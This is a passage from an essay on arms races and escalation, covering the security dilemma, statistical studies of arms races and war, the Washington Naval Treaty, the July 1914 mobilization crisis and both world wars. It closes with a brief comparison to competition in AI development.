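Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", which qualifies any claim that arms races are beyond control. A government has institutional control of its own arms because it can vote down its naval budget in any year. If an arms race continues for a decade, the governments must either not have thought about it or have thought about it and still decided to arm.

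### The security dilemma

Careful governments still arm partly because of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?*. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with ordinary life, where people can put bars on their windows without making others less safe. A navy that protects a country's shipping, however, can also blockade its neighbors.

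Before 1914, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, but no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany's navy was aimed at Britain, but the British often forgot that their own fleet could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

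A British army memorandum of 1903 shows how reasonable each step can look. It favored building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, because Russia might build one there too. If both countries built, Britain would have wasted its money but be no less safe than before, whereas it would be much worse off if only Russia built. Jervis notes that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, which would have left both just as safe and saved them the money.

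The dilemma gets worse when a government assumes that everyone knows its intentions are peaceful. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the U.S. Senate that only a country planning aggression had any reason to fear the NATO treaty. A government that believes this will take its rival's alarm as proof that the rival is planning aggression, and will arm further in response.

### Frightened rivals and aggressors

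Restraint can end an arms race if the rival arms only out of fear, but it may make an attack easier if the rival wants territory. Richardson's equations capture part of this difference. When the first country disarms completely, x is zero and the second country's arms settle at h/b. If the second country has no grievance, h is zero and it disarms too. With b at 0.2 and a grievance of 5, it keeps 25 units of arms while its neighbor has none. The equations don't predict how it will use those arms, because they don't include a decision to attack.

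Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare contrast a "spiral model" of war with a "deterrence model", which explain war by opposite misperceptions. In a spiral, a government threatens a frightened rival and makes it more hostile. When deterrence fails, a government makes concessions to an aggressor, who then asks for more. Jervis, who did much to popularize the security dilemma, also warned against seeing it everywhere. British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about the causes of the First World War.

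Jervis suggests two ways to learn more about a rival without taking a large risk. Inspection gives warning of an attack, though it can't guarantee that a peaceful government will stay peaceful. The two sides can also divide a large bargain into small steps, so that each can see whether the other keeps its word before risking much. Both methods work better for a state that can survive being cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor's aims were clear, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not.

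Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can prove its good intentions without endangering itself only if offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither kind has the advantage. If defense has the advantage, even an aggressor has reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them proves little and only large concessions will convince a rival.

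### Do arms races lead to war?

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending had been rising before the dispute and multiplied the two rates to get an index of the arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 percent).

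His index multiplied the two rates, so it could count one country's buildup as a race. Growth of 20 percent on one side and 2 percent on the other gives a higher product than 6 percent on both. Critics also objected that a world war entered the data as many separate wars between pairs of countries. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983), Paul Diehl changed the index and the coding of disputes and covered the years from 1816 to 1970. He found no apparent relationship between arms races and escalation. Only 25 percent of the disputes that followed a mutual buildup became wars, and almost 77 percent of the wars had no arms competition before them.

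Susan Sample reran the tests in 1997, combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* found a positive and significant relationship between arms races and escalation to war whichever combination she used, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one comparison, 14 of 53 disputes after an arms race became wars (26 percent), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8 percent). Sample's later study, *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, found the same pattern in disputes between two major powers and between two minor ones, but not between a major and a minor power.

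All of these studies started from disputes, which creates a selection problem. Arming might prevent many disputes, and these studies would miss those. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals arm and 100 do not. Among those that arm, 20 pairs have a dispute and 10 go to war. Among the others, 60 have a dispute and 15 go to war. Half of the disputes between armed rivals become wars, compared with a quarter of the other disputes, so arming looks twice as dangerous even though fewer of the armed pairs went to war.

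To avoid this problem, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races among long-term rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found more disputes and wars after arms races, which is fairly strong evidence that arms races do not usually deter conflict.

The association between arms races and war does not by itself show that arms races cause wars, because two governments that expect to fight will both buy weapons. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) asked for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues used a statistical model meant to allow for existing hostility, and the association remained. Sample concluded in *Anticipating War?* (2016) that states prepare for wars they expect, but that in territorial conflicts these final preparations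 come after relations have already deteriorated. An earlier buildup could still have contributed to that deterioration.

The most recent large study, Benmelech and Monteiro's *Military Spending and War* (2025), is mild evidence for the opposite. It used data on 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher military spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run. Ten years after a 12 percent increase in spending, conflict was about 2 percent less likely than average. The risk fell by 3.6 percent in democracies and rose by 0.84 percent in autocracies, which may reflect the difference between defensive and aggressive governments. But most of the conflicts were civil wars, and an arms race involves more than one country's spending. The study found no significant effect on direct conflict between pairs of countries.

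The statistics therefore support the view that arms races make war more likely, or at least are a sign that it is more likely, but do not make it inevitable. Even the First World War, which followed an arms race, depended on the decisions governments made in July 1914.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have also stopped an arms race by agreement. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or building fleets of huge new battleships. On February 6, 1922, these three countries, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited the total tonnage of their largest warships:

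| | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the five countries agreed not to start building any battleships for ten years, and they scrapped many old and half-built ones.

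The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Governments had to tell one another when they began a replacement ship, and give its dimensions and "standard displacement". The treaty defined this as the ship's weight when fully manned and ready for sea, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. For anything else, each navy relied on its attachés and spies. They could easily count battleships, which take years to build in large shipyards, but not weigh them. Countries did cheat on weight, mostly with smaller ships. Italy's Zara-class cruisers, for example, exceeded the 10,000-ton limit for their type by well over 1,000 tons.

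The competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on their number, and all five navies soon built cruisers of about the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. In London in 1930, they and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept these limits. All five countries extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.

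The system lapsed because Japan decided to leave it. Many Japanese naval officers had always resented a battleship limit set at three fifths of the American one, and they gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required. It demanded equality, the United States and Britain refused, and Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. The limits expired at the end of that year. In 1937 all three countries were building battleships again, and Japan began the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons.

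For about fourteen years, then, rivals jointly controlled battleship building, the most expensive part of the race. This was possible partly because only five governments had to agree, and all of them wanted to save money after the war. Battleships were also slow to build and hard to hide, so a country that discovered a secret program would have had time to respond before the new ships could fight. In Jervis's framework, each country had little to lose from being cheated. The treaty reduced that risk further by freezing most fortifications and naval bases in the western Pacific, which made it harder for the American and Japanese fleets to attack each other across the ocean and helped Japan accept a smaller fleet.

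The limits did not remove Japan's ambitions in China or its resentment of the ratio. In Richardson's equations, these are grievances, and they can restart an arms race however few ships are left. Japan's government chose to give notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, although it could have stayed and no technical process forced it out.

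## July 1914 and the claim that mobilization took over

On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and later sent it an ultimatum. Twelve days after the ultimatum, Britain declared war on Germany. Many writers have since argued that statesmen lost control of the crisis to military plans.

### War by timetable

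The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave this idea its best-known name in *War by Timetable* (1969). To mobilize, a country called up its reservists, equipped them and sent them to the frontier by train. Van Evera, in *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*, a set of lecture notes, cites estimates that mobilization multiplied the armies of France and Russia by about 2.5 and those of Germany and Austria-Hungary by about 2.8. In its strong form, the argument runs like this:

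1. Railway staffs had spent years on the mobilization plans, and nobody could change a plan at short notice or carry out only half of it.
2. A country that mobilized even a few days after its enemy might lose the war, so each mobilization forced the next.
3. Germany's plan led straight from mobilization to an attack.
4. Once Russia had mobilized, therefore, even statesmen who wanted peace could not stop the war.

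Barbara Tuchman told a similar story in *The Guns of August* (1962), in which heads of state try to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". The historian Marc Trachtenberg quotes this line in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914?* (2017) and remarks that such claims have always appealed to people because they absolve political leaders of blame. David Lloyd George, who sat in the British cabinet in 1914, wrote in his memoirs that the nations had "slithered over the brink". Taylor himself had earlier blamed people more than train schedules. His *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* traced the war to the incompetence of the Kaiser and his chancellor and the ambitions of German generals, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016).

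### From the ultimatum to August 4

| 1914 | Step | Who could still have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia two days to accept an ultimatum written to be unacceptable | Austria-Hungary, or Germany by withdrawing its support |
| July 25 | Russia and France begin preliminary measures, which would let them mobilize faster later; Serbia rejects a key demand | Every government |
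| July 28 | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | Austria-Hungary, or Germany by restraining it |
| July 29 | Austria-Hungary shells Belgrade; Russia announces partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only | Austria-Hungary and Russia, by negotiating |
| July 30 | Germany briefly urges Austria-Hungary to compromise; Russia orders general mobilization | The Tsar, by refusing his generals |
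| July 31 | Germany orders preliminary measures and demands that Russia stop | Russia by standing down, or Germany by waiting |
| August 1 | Germany and France mobilize; Germany declares war on Russia | The Kaiser, by giving up the war plan |
| August 3 | Germany declares war on France | Germany, at a high military price |
| August 4 | Germany invades Belgium; Britain declares war | Britain could stay out, but not stop the war |

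Before July 29, the hurry was mostly diplomatic. The Austro-Hungarian army could not attack Serbia until August 12, but Germany urged its ally to declare war at once, before other powers could mediate. On July 28, the Kaiser finally read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum and wrote that there was no longer any cause for war. He proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and then negotiate. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, waited half a day, then passed on only a vague version of the proposal.

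Germany had known about Russia's preliminary measures since July 26 or 27, but Bethmann did not seriously try to restrain Austria-Hungary until he sent telegrams at about 3 a.m. on July 30. No timetable had prevented him from sending them earlier.

*The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) estimates that governments detected most of the secret mobilization measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within one to two days. A country that moved first could therefore gain a lead of two to four days at most. Russia sent out its order for general mobilization at about 6 p.m. on July 30. Germany had reliable confirmation at 11:45 the next morning and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m.

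Seventy-five minutes is very little time for such a decision, but the Germans had largely made it already. On the afternoon of July 30, before anyone in Berlin knew of the Russian order, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, had pressed Bethmann to commit to deciding on mobilization by noon the next day. The Russian order gave the government a justification for what it was close to doing.

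Generals disagreed about how much a delay would matter. Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French army, told the cabinet that France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for every day it fell behind. Moltke warned Austria-Hungary that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". But the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, thought Germany could mobilize two or three days after Russia and still finish first. At Joffre's rate, France would have lost 20 to 48 miles by falling two to four days behind. That would have been a serious loss, but the German army later advanced much farther without winning the war.

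Mobilization was self-reinforcing only up to a point. French and Russian officials received exaggerated reports of German preparations and stepped up their own, which in turn alarmed Germany. But an army that has called up all its reservists cannot mobilize further, so this loop would have ended with several large armies waiting at their frontiers if Germany had not planned to attack next.

### Why mobilization meant war for Germany

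Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its war plan, named after the former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, was to send seven of its eight armies west to defeat France quickly, mostly by marching through neutral Belgium, and then turn them against Russia. The plan depended on Russia mobilizing more slowly, so each day that Russia prepared while Germany waited made it less likely to work. Terence Zuber, a military historian, argues that after 1920 retired German officers portrayed Schlieffen's memorandum as a nearly infallible recipe for victory that Moltke had spoiled. Germany's 1914 plan still required marching through Belgium, whatever Schlieffen had intended.

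The German armies needed the railway junction at the Belgian fortress city of Liège, where the Belgians could destroy the bridges and tunnels. Moltke thought he could capture them intact only by surprise, before Belgium had prepared its defenses. German troops therefore had to attack almost as soon as mobilization began. Van Evera writes that Germany's only plan for mobilizing was also a plan to attack.

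The army kept the planned attack on Liège so secret that Bethmann did not learn of it until July 31. He had been deciding how far to let the crisis go, unaware that his own country's mobilization included an invasion. Wiener compared this kind of lack of information to ataxia, but here the army had withheld the information deliberately.

Russia's plans were also offensive, but its army could mobilize and then wait. On July 31, Tsar Nicholas II told the Kaiser that it was technically impossible to stop Russia's preparations, but promised that his troops would not do anything provocative while negotiations continued.

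Russia's generals had made a similar technical argument for mobilizing against Germany as well as Austria-Hungary. They told the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that they had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone, and that improvising one would disrupt the railways and delay any later general mobilization. Yet on July 24 and 25 they had let the ministers approve a partial mobilization in principle without mentioning these problems. Van Evera suspects that they never prepared such a plan because they thought it dangerous to leave the German border unguarded, and that they then exaggerated how hard a partial mobilization would be.

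The Tsar showed that he could stop the process. He approved general mobilization on July 29, but that evening, after receiving a telegram from the Kaiser, he canceled it and allowed only partial mobilization. The next afternoon, Sazonov and the generals persuaded him to order general mobilization after all.

### The Kaiser tries to turn the army around

On August 1, shortly after the Kaiser signed the mobilization order, a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London suggesting that Britain would guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. The ambassador had misunderstood the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey. The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia.

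Moltke refused. According to the popular history site HistoryNet, he answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men, that the arrangements had taken a year of work, and that the result would be a disorganized mob without supplies. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, a famous field marshal, would have given him a different answer. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, the Kaiser told King George V by telegram that evening that "technical reasons" prevented him from canceling the mobilization, but that he would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality. He also had an aide order the troops bound for Luxembourg to stop. They moved on only after London cleared up the misunderstanding and the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked.

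Moltke had not asked the head of his railway department, General Hermann von Staab, whether the change was possible. Staab learned of the exchange after the war and took it as an insult to his department. In 1925 he published a book of tables showing how the railways could have moved four armies, about a million men, to the east in ten days.

Staab was defending his reputation, and nobody ever tested his schedule. It also covered only four armies, while the Kaiser had asked about the whole army. In 1913 the General Staff had stopped updating its detailed plan for a large deployment in the east, so Moltke was probably right that an immediate switch would have caused confusion. His claim that a switch was impossible is much weaker, since railway officers regularly practiced rerouting trains.

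Moltke also had a military reason to refuse. France had ordered mobilization that afternoon, and he did not want to leave the German frontier open because of one telegram. This was a judgment about risk, which the Kaiser had the authority to overrule. If he had, Germany would still have gone to war with Russia, though the war might have been much smaller.

### The cult of the offensive

The plans depended on speed because generals in every major army believed that attackers had the advantage. But the machine gun, barbed wire and railways had made defense much stronger, as the recent wars in South Africa and Manchuria had shown. Van Evera calls this belief the "cult of the offensive" and blames it for much of the crisis.

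The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove mathematically that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, their advantage grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch ignored that defenders can shoot from a trench while attackers have to cross open ground.

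Van Evera argues that a small lead in mobilization matters only if it lets an army conquer territory. If leaders had known how strong defense was, Russia would have had less to fear from mobilizing late, and Germany could have held its western border and fought only a limited war in the east. Jack Snyder, another political scientist who developed this argument in the 1980s, traced the preference for offense partly to the armies' own interests, since offensive plans brought them prestige and independence.

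Leaders also believed that they or their enemies could mobilize in secret. Joffre thought Germany might have been doing so for a week. Sazonov seems to have hoped that Russia could order general mobilization without Germany noticing. The next morning, the German ambassador brought the Russian foreign ministry one of the red posters calling up reservists all over St. Petersburg.

On this explanation, the supposed technical compulsion was a mistake that people could have corrected. But the evidence for it is indirect, and Van Evera concludes only that the desire to move first caused the war "in some modest measure". The explanation also fits poorly with what some generals privately expected. Trachtenberg discusses research by the historian Stig Förster, who found that Moltke and others in the German army understood how terrible a modern war would be and doubted that it would be short. If so,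 Moltke's pressure for war did not come simply from a belief in easy victory.

### Gamble, plan or shared failure

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany had wanted the war. He pointed to a meeting on December 8, 1912, at which Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". German leaders feared Russia would be too strong to defeat once it had finished expanding its army and railways in about 1917. Bethmann later admitted that the war had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war, one that a country starts because it expects to be weaker later.

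Other historians think that Germany gambled. Van Evera's lecture notes attribute this view to Konrad Jarausch, who wrote *The Illusion of Limited War* (2012). In this account, Germany preferred peace to a war with France and Russia, but knowingly risked such a war so that Austria-Hungary could crush Serbia. At the other extreme, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred even a world war to peace.

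Bethmann's behavior helps decide between these views. A chancellor who badly wanted to avoid a continental war should have restrained Austria-Hungary when he learned of Russia's measures on July 26 or 27. Bethmann kept urging it on, which counts against the view that the war was an accident. But if he had wanted a world war, he would have had no reason to try to restrain Austria-Hungary on the night of July 29 to 30.

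Bethmann Hollweg changed his mind a few hours after a telegram warned that Britain would probably fight, and after news of Russia's partial mobilization suggested that Russia was not bluffing. Nobody can say for certain which persuaded him. If it was Britain, he may have been content with a war against France and Russia alone, as some of Fischer's followers believe. If it was Russia, he had probably been gambling that Russia would back down, as Jarausch argues.

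Fischer's idea of a long-prepared war is harder to defend. Germany was spending only about 3.5 percent of its national income on its armed forces and had hardly coordinated its plans with Austria-Hungary's. Moltke asked his ally only at the last minute to concentrate its army against Russia, and it refused.

Trachtenberg's main objection is that French and Russian leaders thought in similar ways. On July 30 a senior French general wrote that France would never find a better occasion for war. On August 6, after the fighting had begun, President Raymond Poincaré noted that the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept an American offer to mediate. Copeland and Stephen Schuker, replying to Trachtenberg in the same volume, argue that France and Russia accepted war only because they thought Germany was about to force it on them. Their argument is stronger than Trachtenberg's where July is concerned.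 Poincaré wrote his note after Germany had invaded Belgium, and a government under attack may reasonably reject a truce that it would have welcomed two weeks earlier.

Scholars also disagree about what leaders knew. Trachtenberg argued in a 1990 article that statesmen on both sides understood that general mobilization meant war, and chose it anyway. Van Evera writes in his lecture notes that Sazonov and the Tsar did not understand this when they approved the first measures on July 24 and 25. Germany's foreign secretary added to the confusion on July 27 by assuring other governments that Germany would accept a partial Russian mobilization.

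By July 30, ignorance is a much weaker excuse. Germany had warned Russia on July 29 that it would mobilize too, and the Tsar's cancellation that evening suggests he knew how much was at stake. Trachtenberg adds that the Russians would not have tried to keep their measures secret if they had thought them harmless. The general who ran Russia's mobilization later wrote that he had considered the war decided on July 24.

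Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility more widely. Clark blames Russia's early measures for sharply raising the danger and criticizes Poincaré and Grey as well as the Germans and Austrians. He asks how the war came about rather than why, and shows how decisions in several capitals combined to produce a war that few of the decision-makers had intended. His account resembles the timetable argument in describing a largely unintended war, but he attributes it to people's choices.

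### Could they have stopped?

*Decisions for War, 1914–1917* (Hamilton and Herwig, 2004) found that in each great power roughly five to ten people decided to go to war, and that they recognized the hazards. Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, had blamed the war on a political and military "doomsday machine". *“Military Doomsday Machine”?* (Herwig, 2011) replies that talk of an unintended slide is contrary to the evidence and makes everyone equally guilty. It notes that the alliances did not force Germany to support an Austro-Hungarian attack on Serbia. Italy, a member of the same alliance, judged that Austria-Hungary had provoked the war and stayed out until 1915.

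Leaders also gave up time for political reasons, even though they supposedly could not spare a day. Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometers behind the border so that nobody could accuse France of starting the war. Bethmann delayed German mobilization, hoping that Russia would mobilize first and take the blame, and the war ministry was furious about the lost day.

Earlier crises are further evidence against the timetable argument. In *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), a discussion among four scholars, the moderator points out that the great powers had managed previous Balkan crises without a general war. During the crisis of 1912, Austria-Hungary secretly mobilized troops near the Russian border, and Russia did not attack. But Germany did not mobilize that year, so the episode does not disprove the narrower claim that German mobilization meant war.

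Part of the timetable argument holds up. Trachtenberg considers it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilization cut short negotiations that might have succeeded. On July 31, Grey was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would not help them if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, but by then Berlin already knew of the Russian order. Trachtenberg warns against taking this too far, because although mobilization left governments too little time to negotiate, they had become interested in a compromise only when it made the danger real.

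Each government kept institutional control of its own army until the end. But in about the last two days, they lost the chance to stop without an agreement, because a government that halted alone would have had to trust its rivals to halt too. They might have reached an agreement with a few more days, but several of them had spent the previous week making sure there would not be time for one.

### 1914 as a warning

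President John F. Kennedy read *The Guns of August* before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. His brother Robert recalled in *Thirteen Days* that the president did not want anyone to write a similar book about the crisis. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down.

Tuchman's account probably encouraged useful caution, even though later research has weakened it. But different explanations of 1914 suggest different policies. If leaders lost control of their armies, governments in a crisis should slow down and avoid alarming one another. If Germany knowingly gambled on its rivals' weakness, governments should also make clear early that they will fight, which Britain did not do until July 29.

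In a 2023 interview with *The Economist*, Kissinger said that the United States and China were in a classic pre-World War I situation, and he counted AI among the main reasons to settle their differences quickly. The competition over AI resembles 1914 in some ways. Small groups make the important decisions, they may fear that a rival is making progress in secret, and some believe that whoever gets ahead by a few months will win everything.

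AI development differs from the 1914 mobilizations in the features that matter most to the timetable argument. A company can stop training a model and resume a month later, and training doesn't require attacking anyone, whereas German mobilization required an attack on Liège. The people involved also have months rather than hours to negotiate. If they still feel unable to stop, the most likely cause is the one Van Evera found in the 1914 crisis, a belief that a small lead will be decisive. The generals of 1914 could have checked that belief against several recent wars, but there is no comparable record for AI, so people who feel compelled to race are relying on a forecast.

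## Wars that outgrow their aims, 1914 to 1945

Most governments that went to war in August 1914 expected to fight for a few months. The war lasted more than four years and killed about nine million soldiers, and a second one began 21 years after it ended. Many writers concluded that industrial war reinforces itself, because each side's effort forces a greater effort from the other and the losses become a reason to keep fighting.

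### Clausewitz's extremes

The idea is older than industrial war. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz compares war to a fight between two wrestlers and derives three "reciprocal actions" from this. First, a side that uses force without restraint gains an advantage over a gentler enemy, so the enemy has to do the same. Second, each side must try to disarm the other completely, because an enemy who still has weapons may yet win. Third, each side tries to exceed the other's means and determination, which makes the other increase its own. In pure theory, only the strength of the two sides limits this competition.

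Clausewitz did not think real wars work this way. A war would reach the extreme only if it came from nowhere, consisted of a single blow and settled everything for good. In practice, governments know something about each other beforehand. They cannot bring their whole territory, population and alliances into action at once, and a defeated state often hopes to recover later. Also, if one side holds back, from weakness or reluctance, the other in turn has a reason to limit its own effort.

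Governments also fight for a political object, which Clausewitz thought should determine how much effort they make. He argued that a war, unlike the explosion of a mine, lasts long enough for "a guiding intelligence" to change its course. But he also wrote that a trifling quarrel between two hostile peoples can cause "a perfect explosion", and that the stronger the motives are, the closer a war comes to the theoretical extreme. He believed that governments would still be pursuing a policy in such a war, but several people who lived through the First World War doubted it.

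### Explanations from the world wars

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who had served in the Russian army, blamed war on a difference in growth rates. In *Manhood of Humanity* (1921), he argued that technical knowledge multiplies, because each discovery helps people make others, while law and government grow only by addition. If both start at 1, and in each generation technology doubles while institutions gain 1, then after six generations technology has reached 64 and institutions 7. Korzybski thought this widening gap eventually destroys the social balance and leads to "readjustment by means of violence and force".

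The gap between laws and machines is a metaphor, since nobody has a common unit for measuring both. It also explains why wars start better than why they grow. And although governments were far slower to create anything that could end the war, some institutions adapted to it very quickly. Britain created a Ministry of Munitions in June 1915, a few weeks after a scandal over shell shortages, and it soon controlled much of the country's industry.

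The German writer Ernst Jünger, a former infantry officer, described "total mobilization" in a 1930 essay. Kings had fought with professional armies and only part of their wealth, so they had reason to stop before they ruined themselves. Modern states turn all work into war work, even a woman's sewing at home, and nothing remains outside the war to limit it. Jünger found this mobilization magnificent and thought that it largely carries itself out.

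The critic Walter Benjamin attacked Jünger's circle the same year in a review that Berry quotes at length in *L'Intelligence Artificielle, c'est la Guerre*. Benjamin accused these writers of describing industrial killing in the language of heroism and fate, which kept them from understanding it. He argued that modern society produces more machines and power than private business can use and gives the public no say in their purpose, so the surplus is used in war. Any future war, he wrote, would also be "a slave revolt of technology". Jünger saw mobilization as destiny, but Benjamin thought it came from a social order that people could change. Berry sees the same problem in AI, where ethics boards discuss how to use systems that others have already decided to build.

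It is hard to find in 1914 the surplus productive capacity that Walter Benjamin thought drove societies to war. The armies ran short of shells within months, and governments had to build most of the factories they needed after the war had begun.

In *The Century of Total War* (1951), the French sociologist Raymond Aron argued that the First World War grew because of a "technical surprise". Generals had planned for a few decisive battles, but factories replaced whatever the armies used up, and neither side could win quickly. Because a quarrel over Serbia could not justify millions of deaths, governments gave the war grander purposes, such as destroying militarism or liberating nations, which left less room for compromise.

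Losses in a war can prevent peace. Suppose a government would accept a gain worth 50 and its enemy is willing to concede 60, so they can make peace. If the government loses 80 and then insists on getting at least that much back, the same offer is no longer enough. Economists call this the sunk-cost error, because the 80 is gone whatever the government does next. But a government can overspend without making that error. If it wants something worth 100, and its generals promise every year that spending another 40 will bring victory, it makes sense each year to continue, even though it will have spent 200 after five years.

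### Shells and war aims, 1914 to 1918

British output, by the Ministry of Munitions' figures, grew enormously:

| | 1914 (from August) | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shells (millions) | 0.5 | 6.0 | 45.7 | 76.2 | 67.3 |
| Machine guns | 300 | 6,100 | 33,500 | 79,700 | 120,900 |
| Aircraft | 200 | 1,900 | 6,100 | 14,700 | 32,000 |

Before attacking on the Somme on July 1, 1916, the British fired about 1.5 million shells in a week, a quarter of everything their factories had made in 1915. According to History News Network's *When We Think of Industrialization We Think of Henry Ford* (2014), the German defenses survived largely intact, and nearly 20,000 British soldiers died on the first day. Commanders who had underestimated machines before the war now expected too much of them, and responded to failure by asking for more machines.

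Shell production could reinforce itself only through the enemy's response, and there is good evidence that it did. Two months into the Battle of the Somme, Germany's new army leaders, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, demanded twice as much ammunition and three times as many guns and machine guns by the following spring. This is almost exactly Clausewitz's third reciprocal action, in which each side increases its effort to outmatch the other. The program overloaded the German railways and coal supply and missed its targets.

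British shell production was approaching a limit too. Between 1915 and 1916 it grew fast enough to double every four months, but between 1916 and 1917 only fast enough to double about every sixteen months. In 1918 monthly output hardly changed.

War aims fit Aron's account less neatly. Britain said in August 1914 that it was fighting for Belgium. In November 1916 Lord Lansdowne, a former foreign secretary, urged the British cabinet to consider a negotiated peace, and his colleagues rejected the idea. By January 1917 the Allies were also publicly demanding freedom for the Czechs, Slovaks and Romanians of Austria-Hungary and the removal of the Ottoman Empire from Europe. But Germany's aims were already huge in September 1914. The hope of victory had enlarged them, not the need to justify losses, most of which were still to come. A program drafted for the chancellor would have made Belgium a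 vassal state, taken iron-ore fields from France and put much of the European economy under German leadership.

Russia's losses even had the opposite effect. They helped bring down two governments in 1917, and the second revolution brought to power leaders who wanted to leave the war. The political scientist Hein Goemans offers an explanation in *War and Punishment* (2000). In a regime like imperial Germany's, leaders could expect to lose power, and perhaps their freedom or lives, after even a modest defeat, so they had little to lose by gambling on a victory large enough to satisfy the public. If Goemans is right, losses enlarge war aims mainly when the leaders who would be held responsible for them are still in power.

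The fighting stopped quickly once leaders wanted it to. On September 29, 1918, Ludendorff told his government to seek an armistice, and the war in the west ended six weeks later, with German troops still in Belgium and France. Germany stopped partly from exhaustion, since it was losing its allies, its army was retreating and its sailors had mutinied. The Allies had more choice. The American commander, John Pershing, wanted to fight on until Germany surrendered unconditionally, but Ferdinand Foch, the Allied supreme commander, said that the armistice terms gave the Allies what they wanted and that nobody had the right to shed more blood. The Allies stopped while their factories were producing more aircraft and machine guns than ever.

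### From factories to cities

In September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians from the air. Britain, France and Germany all agreed, provided their enemies did the same, although German aircraft bombed Warsaw that month. By 1945, bombing had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in Germany and Japan. The main decisions were these:

| Date | Decision | Who made it |
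|---|---|---|
| May 15, 1940 | Britain allows raids on industrial targets in the Ruhr, in western Germany | Churchill's War Cabinet |
| September 1940 | Germany concentrates its bombing on London | Hitler and his air force commander, Göring |
| February 14, 1942 | British bombers are to aim mainly at the morale of civilians, especially industrial workers | The Air Ministry, with the government's support |
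| January 21, 1943 | Britain and the United States are to wreck Germany's war economy and undermine its people's morale | The two countries' chiefs of staff, with Churchill's and Roosevelt's approval |
| September 25, 1944 | Oil becomes the first priority | The British and American air staffs |
| March 9, 1945 | American bombers set fire to Tokyo | General Curtis LeMay |

Retaliation helped start the escalation of bombing between Britain and Germany. On the night of August 24, 1940, German aircraft bombed central London, apparently by mistake. Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the next night, and in September Hitler ordered heavy attacks on London. But the historian Richard Overy points out in *The Bombing War* (2013) that Britain had decided in May to bomb German industry, months before the German campaign against British cities.

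The Royal Air Force (RAF) turned to area bombing, in which crews aim at a whole district, mainly because of a technical failure. It had lost so many bombers in daylight that it switched to flying at night, when crews could not find their targets. In August 1941 a civil servant, David Butt, compared the crews' reports with photographs taken from their aircraft. Of the crews who said they had attacked the target, only a third had come within five miles of it, an area of nearly 80 square miles. Over the Ruhr, only a tenth had.

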